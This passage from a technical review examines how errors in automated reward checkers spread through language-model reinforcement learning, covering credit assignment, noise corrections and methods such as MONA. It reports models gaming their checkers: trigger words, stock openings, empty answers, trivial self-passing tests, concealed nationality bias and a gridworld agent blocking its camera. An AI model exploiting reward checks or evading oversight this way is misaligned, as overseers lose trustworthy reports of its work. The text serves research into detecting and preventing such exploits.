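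It also matters whether mistakes fall on whole groups or on single responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed every verdict in up to 15% of groups, and validation reward fell by less than 2 points. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A group baseline would produce this pattern. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every verdict changes the rewards from eight zeros to eight ones, and every advantage is still 0. Reversing only one verdict pushes the model toward that wrong answer and away from the other seven.

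*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, these runs had a fixed number of passes over the data, a penalty for drift and no clipping of probability ratios. Restoring the clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so some of the drop came from the training setup.

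A model can appear to learn even at J = 0. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that PPO-style clipping favours what a model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group of researchers found gains on other models and considers the clipping effect too small to matter. The cause is still disputed, but a rising test score is weak evidence that the rewards were informative.

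Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes covers 16 studies, but it lists the training algorithm for only one, by Lv and colleagues, and includes no measurement of credit by token position. Their recommended checklist for future studies includes error rates, random seeds and a trusted reward alongside the training reward, but not the return estimator.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

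If the error rates are known, the expected reward can be corrected. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the reported reward R with

$$\hat R = \frac{R - \rho^+}{J}$$

Suppose a wrong answer is accepted with probability ρ⁺ and a correct one is rejected with probability ρ⁻. The reported reward then averages ρ⁺ + Jr*, where r* is the correct reward and J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Subtracting ρ⁺ from the reported reward and dividing by J gives a corrected reward, R̂, that averages exactly r*. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, R̂ is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The smaller J is, the more the division magnifies the noise.

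The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the log-probability gradient of an accepted answer by ρ⁻ and that of a rejected answer by ρ⁻ − 1, which here gives +0.2 and −0.8. The average multipliers are

$$\text{right answer: } (1-\rho^-)\rho^- + \rho^-(\rho^- - 1) = 0$$

$$\text{wrong answer: } \rho^+\rho^- + (1-\rho^+)(\rho^- - 1) = -J$$

Right answers therefore have no net effect, while wrong answers become less likely, which raises the probability of right ones. The average update is J times the update that correct rewards would give.

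GRPO cancels both corrections, which only rescale the reward or add a constant to it. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division. Their backward version subtracts the average of the other responses' corrected rewards, and their forward version subtracts nothing further.

The comparison with uncorrected GRPO is hard to interpret. With fixed error rates, the backward version is RLOO on the uncorrected rewards, multiplied by a constant. The forward multipliers equal R − (1 − ρ⁻), which is REINFORCE with a constant baseline. Neither changes the average direction of an unbiased estimator. Any improvement must come from the removed division, from the size of the updates relative to the drift penalty, or from how the new baseline interacts with noise and clipping. The comparison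 doesn't include plain RLOO on the faulty rewards, which would separate these causes.

Correcting for the checker's errors can improve results substantially. In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, so the theory predicts learning. But uncorrected GRPO lowered the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward version raised it to 31.2% and the forward version to 31.9%. Like GRPO, both versions give every token of a response the same multiplier, so the gain didn't come from dividing credit differently among tokens.

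Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate of real checkers during training by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a small language model, TinyV. The table gives average scores on the same six benchmarks. "Second opinions" means that TinyV could overturn rejections, with no other change to GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rules and second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
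|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Overturning rejections without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models. TinyV may have accepted wrong answers along with the right ones that had been wrongly rejected, but the table can't show whether it did.

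Knowing the error rates doesn't help with every kind of wrong label. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with wrong answers the model itself had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Two average rates don't describe these mistakes, because they depend on the question and on which wrong answer the model gives.

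### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

J also fails to describe mistakes that depend on a response's wording. Let w be the multiplier that a response receives and g its log-probability gradient. For responses of equal correctness, Cai and colleagues split the average update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,g \mid r^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid r^*]\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid r^*] + \operatorname{Cov}(w, g \mid r^*)$$

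Random mistakes affect only the first part. If the checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, the second part pushes the model towards using that word. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first and the checker makes no other mistakes. J is then 0.99, which looks excellent, but it falls to 0 if every wrong answer eventually contains the word.

With a clean checker, the model in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks solved 85.6% at the first attempt. When the checker accepted every response containing the trigger word "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. According to Gupta and Joshi, the size of the drop followed the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start.

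When a trusted checker replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, training was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing collapse required a trusted check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Checkers with natural flaws give similar results. One model was trained against a judge model that accepted stock opening phrases, and 94% of its responses became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

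A false positive does less harm if the model can't produce it at will. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tests that missed real bugs. The gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat a mistake matters more than the checker's error rate. This also explains much of the disagreement between papers that call imperfect checkers good enough and papers that call noisy data destructive.

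### Comparing estimators under the same rewards

Bereket and Leskovec isolated the estimator's effect by keeping the rewards the same and changing only the estimator, using outcomes that are random by nature. As described earlier, GRPO drove probability predictions to extremes, while RLOO, GRPO without the division, and PPO at λ = 1 kept them accurate.

Their analysis shows how the division changes the direction of the update. Let y be the true probability of the event, r₁ and r₀ the rewards that a prediction earns if the event does or doesn't happen, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of those rewards across predictions. GRPO's average advantage is then approximately

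$$y\,\frac{r_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-y)\,\frac{r_0-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Without the two standard deviations, this would be the true advantage. As predictions rise above 0.5, the rewards for being wrong vary more than those for being right, so σ₀ exceeds σ₁. The division then reduces the penalty for overconfidence, so predictions become more overconfident.

This seems to conflict with Rad and colleagues' result that division by σ never changes the sign of learning. But their checker errs separately on each response, whereas here one random outcome scores the whole group. Real checkers may fall in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

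Clipping had little to do with the overconfidence. In the synthetic test, Bereket and Leskovec got nearly identical results with one or ten updates per batch and with clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence, since all four methods predicted 67% to 68% of the gene-perturbation outcomes correctly. Each response in the synthetic test was a single token, so there were no earlier actions to receive credit, and PPO's λ never varied.

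In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of training with and without a critic under faulty rewards. They trained dialogue assistants on scores from an unreliable reward model and evaluated them with GPT-4o. Both PPO and GRPO collapsed as the assistants exploited the reward model by writing longer responses. PPO ended with an average score of 40.1% and GRPO with 36.2%. Their own method, PPO with a critic designed to ignore irrelevant features of the text, ended at 83.8%.

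An ordinary critic therefore gave little protection, as one would expect if it learned to predict the faulty score. The experiment doesn't show how much the critic matters in general, because it didn't inject the reward model's mistakes and the methods also differ in ways other than how they use the final reward.

Zhu and colleagues plotted credit by token position and found that it was concentrated near the end of PPO's correct answers. They attribute this to noisy rewards, but GAE produces the same pattern from a correct reward if λ is below 1 and the critic's estimates are flat. Plotting the same responses with correct rewards would distinguish between the two causes.

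### Earlier work on noisy rewards

The backward correction resembles an earlier method from *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). Wang, Liu and Li described reward errors with a table of probabilities, one for each pair of true and reported rewards. Inverting the table gives a corrected reward that is right on average. With two possible rewards, the table's determinant is J. They developed the method for Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by bootstrapping.

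*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared return estimators by training agents to collect health kits in a three-dimensional maze. Some agents used multi-step Q-learning or an actor-critic method, both of which bootstrap, and others used Monte Carlo returns cut off after a fixed number of steps. In one test, the reward was +1 for each kit. In another, the reward was the scaled change in the agent's health, which is noisier because health drops only every eighth step and can't exceed 100.

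One study found that Monte Carlo training was more stable under the noisier reward. The cutoff limits how many noisy rewards enter each return, which may explain this result even though bootstrapping might be expected to reduce noise. The rewards were frequent and none of them was wrong, so the result may not apply to a single mistaken reward at the end. The study compared scores and did not measure the credit that individual actions received.

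### The missing experiment on λ

A brief search found no experiment that varies λ while injecting errors into the final reward, although one may exist. Such an experiment could combine two existing setups. Egashira and colleagues built their faulty checkers on tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, and *Le Critique* compared two values of λ on tasks from the same collection, without injecting errors.

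The comparison in *Le Critique* also shows how to choose values of λ. It compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which leaves 40% of the final reward's direct weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. The lower setting gave significantly higher rewards with both of the critics tested. Comparing 1 with 0.95 would have missed this range. For responses of 1,000 tokens, λ = 0.9999, 0.9991 and 0.995 would leave about 90%, 41% and 0.7% of the weight at the first token. An experiment could test these three values along with λ = 1 and the common default of 0.95, and train the critic at λ = 1 throughout so that only the policy's credit changes.

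The injected errors should include random flips of single verdicts and a trigger word that always earns acceptance. The trigger's position matters most, so it would have to appear in the first 5% of the response in some runs and in the last 5% in others. If λ works as the GAE formula implies, a low λ should delay the early exploit until the critic learns that the trigger earns acceptance, and should affect the late exploit much less.

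To test the critic's role, an experiment would train a critic on correct rewards, then switch on the faulty checker with the critic frozen in some runs and still learning in others. RLOO and GRPO, which have no critic, would serve as comparisons. Each setting would need several random seeds and the same number of generated tokens.

A trusted checker would also score every response, without affecting training. Its scores would give the true accuracy at each step and could be used to train a second critic on the same responses. Each token's advantage could then be computed twice, once with the faulty reward and its critic and once with the correct reward and the second critic. The difference between the two values would show how much the credit changed at each position. Sampling new continuations from selected points and scoring them with both checkers would show how much of the mistake the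 first critic had learned.

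## Which changes to credit assignment limit the spread, and at what cost?

Lowering λ weakens the final reward's direct effect on early actions, whether the reward is right or wrong, but the critic can later restore that effect. Several newer methods change other parts of the calculation, such as which tokens receive credit or whether a later reward can credit an earlier step. Most were designed to speed up learning from correct rewards, so we mostly have to infer how they behave under a wrong reward from their formulas rather than from experiments.

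### Traces without a critic, and one value per response

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, adapt GAE's weighted sum to a method that has no critic. Without a critic there are no TD errors, so they put the response's GRPO advantage, A, in place of every one. With γ = 1, a token n steps before the end then receives

$$A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n}) = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{n+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

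GRPO-λ increases the effect of a wrong reward on early tokens because it gives them the most weight. At λ = 0.99, which gave the best results, the first token of a 1,000-token response has 100 times the weight of the last, at least until PPO's clipping takes effect. GAE with a flat critic gives early tokens little weight, since only the last TD error differs from zero.

The method also raises any advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, because large negative updates made training unstable. This nearly removes the damage from a false rejection and most of the penalty for answers that really are wrong, but it increases the damage from a false acceptance. If a checker accepts one of eight wrong answers, GRPO's credits for a first token that all eight share cancel out. With the −0.1 floor, that token receives 2.65 − 7 × 0.1 = +1.95, which the trace then multiplies by about 100.

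The weights also create a false incentive to change the length of a response. Suppose a model solves a question half the time and has just made a mistake that guarantees failure. Every possible next token then has a true advantage of 0, but ending the response receives −0.1 while a token followed by 100 more receives −6.4, so the update favours stopping. When a response is certain to be accepted, the update favours continuing instead.

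GRPO-λ raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points over GRPO, depending on the model. Better placement of credit probably does not explain the gain, because a variant with the reverse of the main method's weighting performed about as well. That variant multiplies each token's loss by a growing trace, which gives late tokens up to 100 times the weight of the first. The larger updates or the limit on negative advantages may matter more. Parthasarathi and colleagues also report that training became less stable, and that a model rewarded for both format and accuracy learned to pursue the easier of the two. They responded by rewarding accuracy alone.

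GRPO uses the average reward for a prompt as the baseline at every token, although the value changes as the response develops. Parthasarathi and colleagues give a bound on the difference:

$$V(s_1) - V(s_t) \le P(\text{the response ends before step } t)$$

The bound holds on average over unfinished responses, but not for each individual response. If every response has exactly 1,000 tokens, the bound's right side is 0 at token 500, which would mean no mistake in the first half could lower the value. The proof replaces an average over possible states with the value of one state. In any case, under an unweighted Monte Carlo return, the mismatch affects only the baseline, so it adds no bias.

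SPPO, a sequence-level form of PPO, keeps a critic but uses only one value per response, so every token receives R − V(s₁). The critic's errors about half-finished text no longer affect the credit, so they can't create a false incentive to stop. The drawback is that a reward error of ε reaches all tokens in full, as under any Monte Carlo return. The advantage over GRPO is that a mistaken reward for one response doesn't change the credit of the others. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, the critic estimates 0.1, and the checker accepts one of them. That response receives +0.9, and each of the others receives −0.1, the same as without the mistake. In GRPO, the mistake changes the others' credit from 0 to −0.38.

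### Credit only where responses differ

A wrong reward reaches fewer tokens if credit goes only to the points where sampled responses diverge. Suppose eight responses split into two groups of four, then into pairs, then into single responses, and the checker accepts one of them by mistake. If the value at each point is the average reward of the responses that continue from it, the values along the accepted response are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Its credits at the three splits are +0.125, +0.25 and +0.5, a total of 0.875, and its other tokens receive 0. If the response has 1,000 tokens, subtracting the group mean from its reward would instead give each one +0.875.

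This also removes all credit for real decisions after the last split. TEMPO, the tree-based method described earlier, avoids that loss by adding the branch credit to the response's ordinary advantage, but the wrong reward then reaches every token again. Small samples also add error. At the last split, each branch contains a single response, so one false acceptance moves the branch's estimated value by a full point. The other response in the pair receives −0.5 at that split, even though the checker scored it correctly. VinePPO reduces this noise by sampling more continuations, which takes more computation.

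*R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates a branch deliberately. The model reviews its own attempt at a task, picks the turn where it first went wrong, and writes a diagnosis. It then restarts from that turn, using the diagnosis as guidance. Training uses both attempts, with the guidance removed, and masks the turns they share. If the model restarts a ten-turn attempt at turn 7, turns 1 to 6 contribute nothing to the reward-based update from that pair, so a wrong final reward on either attempt can't affect them.

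Shi and colleagues argue that the shared turns contain no information about which attempt was better. This is true within a pair, but the group also contains attempts with other openings. Comparing those could show that a plan made at turn 1 was poor, and the mask discards that comparison. The mask also depends on which turn the model chooses to restart from. If the real mistake was at turn 2 and the model restarts at turn 7, the mistake goes uncorrected and later turns get all the credit or blame. A response that the model considers fully successful gets no retry, so it has no shared opening to mask. Such responses could easily include a wrong answer that the model and the checker both accept.

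Another part of the method works against the mask by giving an advantage of 3 to any attempt with the highest reward in its group, while leaving negative advantages unchanged. In a group with equal numbers of successes and failures, a false acceptance would normally receive an advantage of 1, so its effect on the unmasked turns triples. Shi and colleagues report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods on agent and mathematics tasks. Those figures are for the complete method, in which half the training attempts are guided retries.

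### When good steps share the blame

In a task with tools, the model writes a request, such as code to run, then reads the result and continues. The result often shows within seconds whether the request worked, but the only reward comes at the end. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how this affects recovery from failed requests in a multi-turn version of GRPO. Models were more likely to use a tool again after a failed request, and these retries were more common in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. Every step in such an attempt received the same negative advantage, including retries that succeeded. A checker that rejects a correct answer would penalize successful retries in the same way.

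The effect can discourage tool use in general. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average number of tool tokens per turn in right and wrong attempts. The total credit for tool tokens in a prompt's group is proportional to

$$M\sigma\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

where M is the number of turns in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, with each turn counted once. Only the difference in brackets determines the sign. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, each attempt has four turns, and right attempts contain 30 tool tokens per turn against 40 for wrong ones. The tool tokens in right attempts receive +0.58 each and those in wrong attempts −1.73. These add up to about −139, although three quarters of the attempts succeeded. Longer attempts also have more weight when the loss averages over all tokens, and this alone turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of the batches measured.

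The proposed remedy, TACA, raises the advantage of all tool tokens for a prompt by the same amount, just enough to bring a negative average to zero. In the example, this adds 0.13, so a successful retry in a wrong attempt receives −1.60 instead of −1.73, and nearly all of the penalty remains. The increase corrects the total without separating good requests from bad ones. TACA also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools. In addition, it stores tool requests from accepted attempts and trains the model to imitate them across updates. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the tool requests from that attempt can be stored and receive credit repeatedly.

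TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing any one of its three parts lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points. Training used ordinary rewards, so the results show that spreading blame across actions affects accuracy even when the checker is right.

Separating good steps from bad ones takes information that the final reward doesn't contain. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets it from a judge, a language model that stays fixed during training. In the paper's example, a customer wants item A, but the agent selects item B and checks B's stock. The results show that B is the wrong item, but the agent continues with it and corrects the mistake only later. The paper's method, ECHO, penalizes the original selection and the missed chance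 to correct it. It does not add a penalty for the stock check, because the agent could not yet have known about the mistake.

ECHO's judge first reads the whole attempt to find possible errors and repairs. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, using only the information available to the agent at the time. ECHO divides the penalty for one consequence among the actions responsible, so it doesn't count the same damage twice. It also limits the credit for a repair to a fraction of the penalty for the original error. Otherwise the agent could gain net credit by making mistakes and fixing them.

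ECHO adds these corrections to the ordinary advantage, so a wrong final reward still reaches every token, but the corrections can offset it at particular steps. They also still work when every attempt in a group receives the same reward and the ordinary advantages are all zero, as happens once a policy has fully learned an exploit.

The judge's mistakes can have a large effect compared with the final reward. ECHO divides each correction among the tokens of one action, but divides the ordinary advantage among the tokens of the whole attempt. In an attempt of 1,000 tokens, a mistaken correction of −0.1 on a 50-token action therefore has the same effect as an extra advantage of −2 on each of those 50 tokens. To limit such mistakes, Diao and colleagues discard types of evidence on which the judge's estimated error rate is too high. Disabling this filter lowered scores on both benchmarks they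 tested. The remaining mistakes may not be random, and a policy could learn to write actions that the judge overrates.

On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 points higher when trained with ECHO than when trained on the final reward alone, and 2.8 points higher than with a simpler rule that penalizes only the first error. The choice of judge also affected the results, and the judge with the best tool-use score did not produce the best agent. Diao and colleagues measured task performance, which doesn't show how well the corrections would work if the final reward were wrong.

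### Stopping later rewards from crediting earlier steps

The methods above still let a later reward affect earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that connection. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step, usually a whole turn rather than a token, only on the reward for that step. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer also scores how useful each step seems for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the step leads to.

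They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

- A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem.
- A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. By construction, nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agrees with it 70% of the time.
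- An agent in a small grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. It can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box.

Ordinary training produced the unwanted strategy in all three tasks. In the programming task, the model wrote correct but trivial tests that its own code could easily pass. It earned a higher training reward than MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This result held across ten random seeds. In the loan task, the model described otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, without mentioning nationality. Changing only the nationality sharply lowered its score but barely affected MONA's. In the grid, agents blocked the camera when they optimized over a long enough horizon, but not with MONA's one-step horizon.

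The loan result is stronger evidence about the cutoff than about approval. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the first step's reward, so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent's behaviour hardly changed. The grid experiment tested approval more directly. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit.

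MONA does not prevent an exploit within one step, such as code that contains the expected test outputs. It also prevents the agent from learning a good strategy whose value the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a mistake. They do not recommend MONA for current systems. Even with the cutoff, training on later steps can still influence earlier ones because all steps share the same network. MONA therefore removes the incentive for a multi-step exploit but can't guarantee that none appears.

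There is little evidence from outside the original team. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reran the simplest version of the grid task but took the results for PPO-trained agents from data the original team had released. Under ordinary training, the exploit rate was 91.5% and 7.7% of episodes showed the intended behaviour. Under MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. These results confirm the published contrast, but they don't come from an independent training run.

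Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one, whose approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of the exploit. The best version produced no exploits, but only 11.9% of episodes showed the intended behaviour. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little to find the exploit. This overseer had to learn from examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for exploits that nobody has identified.

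### Why a cutoff is not a low λ

Setting λ to 0 may look like the same cutoff, but it leaves the critic's next value in the credit. For the first of two steps,

$$\lambda = 0: \quad r_1 + \gamma V(s_2) - V(s_1) \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:} \quad r_1 + \text{approval} - \text{baseline}$$

Suppose thorough tests lead to an average code reward of 0.5 and trivial tests to 0.9, and the model writes each kind half the time. Ignoring the separate reward for the tests, with γ = 1 and a critic that has learned these averages, V(s₁) is 0.7. At λ = 0, the first step therefore receives the full false advantage, which is +0.2 for trivial tests and −0.2 for thorough ones. Under MONA this advantage is 0, because V(s₂) no longer appears in the estimate. In a two-step task, setting γ to 0 has the same effect, but it leaves the first step with no guidance about the future unless an overseer supplies some.

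Approval can bring the false reward back if it depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the resulting reward. The rewriting step soon learned to hint at nationality again. This score estimates V(s₂) from a sampled continuation, so it contains the same mistake that a critic would have learned, and the cutoff works only if the approval does not depend on outcomes.

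MONA can also use a horizon of several steps. Rewards beyond an action's horizon then have a direct weight of exactly zero, while λ and γ only make distant weights small. But this separates the action from later rewards less fully than a single-step horizon does, because rewards beyond its horizon still train later actions, which affect the rewards inside it.

### A choice for a response of 1,000 tokens

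The table shows how much of each of two errors in the final score reaches a decision at token 100 of a 1,000-token response, with γ = 1. The first is a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second arises when the decision is between two approaches that always give wrong answers, but the checker accepts one of them more often. The table assumes that the critic is exact apart from this exploit.

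| Method | Random error (standard deviation) | Share of the exploit's false advantage, at first | Share after the critic could have learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, or one value per response | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 0.999 | 0.20 | 41% | 100% |
| λ = 0.95 | about 0 | about 0 | 100% |
| λ = 0.95, critic trained on trusted rewards and frozen | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Cutoff after token 200, with approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

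For the random error, λ = 1 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation is the safest start, because the error only adds noise. If the model solves the question half the time, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and the random error adds another 0.25. Matching the precision of 512 responses with exact scores would therefore take 1,024 responses. Scoring each response four times and averaging would reduce that to 640, provided the four errors are independent, and usually takes less compute than generating more text. Lowering λ to 0.999 is worth trying if the critic has proved accurate on unfinished responses, but at 0.95 a flat critic would remove the real signal along with the noise.

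More responses don't limit the spread of false credit from the exploit, and a low λ only delays it. If the exploit can't be fixed in the checker, the best option is to split the response into a plan and a solution, for example at token 200, and train the plan only on approval from an overseer who doesn't see the verdict. If the overseer rates the two approaches equally, the choice between them receives no false credit. However, a truly better approach also receives no credit unless the overseer recognizes it, and the overseer's bias fully affects the plan's training. A frozen critic needs less supervision, but it goes out of date as the policy changes.

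Neither option helps if the exploit is in the last few tokens. The final reward credits those tokens almost directly at every λ, and a cutoff at token 200 leaves them in the same step as the reward. Only a better checker, or enough trusted scores mixed into training, can remove the incentive to produce the exploit.

### Measurements that reveal trouble

Plotting the average advantage and its average absolute value against distance from the end of the response shows where credit is going. The plot should use values from before normalization and separate accepted from rejected responses. At λ = 0.95, credit confined to about the last 60 tokens suggests a flat critic. A positive average advantage in the early tokens of both accepted and rejected responses suggests that the critic's estimates start too low.

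Sampling continuations from a few unfinished responses tests the critic more directly. Scoring each continuation with both the usual checker and a trusted one separates critic error from reward error, as in these illustrative cases:

| Critic's estimate | Average from the usual checker | Average from the trusted checker | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | None visible |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | The critic is wrong |
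| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.25 | The checker is wrong, and the critic hasn't learned its mistake |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.25 | The checker is wrong, and the critic has learned its mistake |

In the third case, a low λ is still protecting early tokens, but only until the critic learns the mistake.

The gap between the reported reward and an independent check is the most important measurement, because the others can look normal while the policy learns an exploit. Checking 200 randomly chosen accepted responses at each checkpoint would detect a rise in false acceptances from 5% to 15%, which is more than three standard errors, but could easily miss a rise from 5% to 7%. The sample should come from the current policy, because a checker that was accurate on earlier responses may fail on those the policy has since learned to write.
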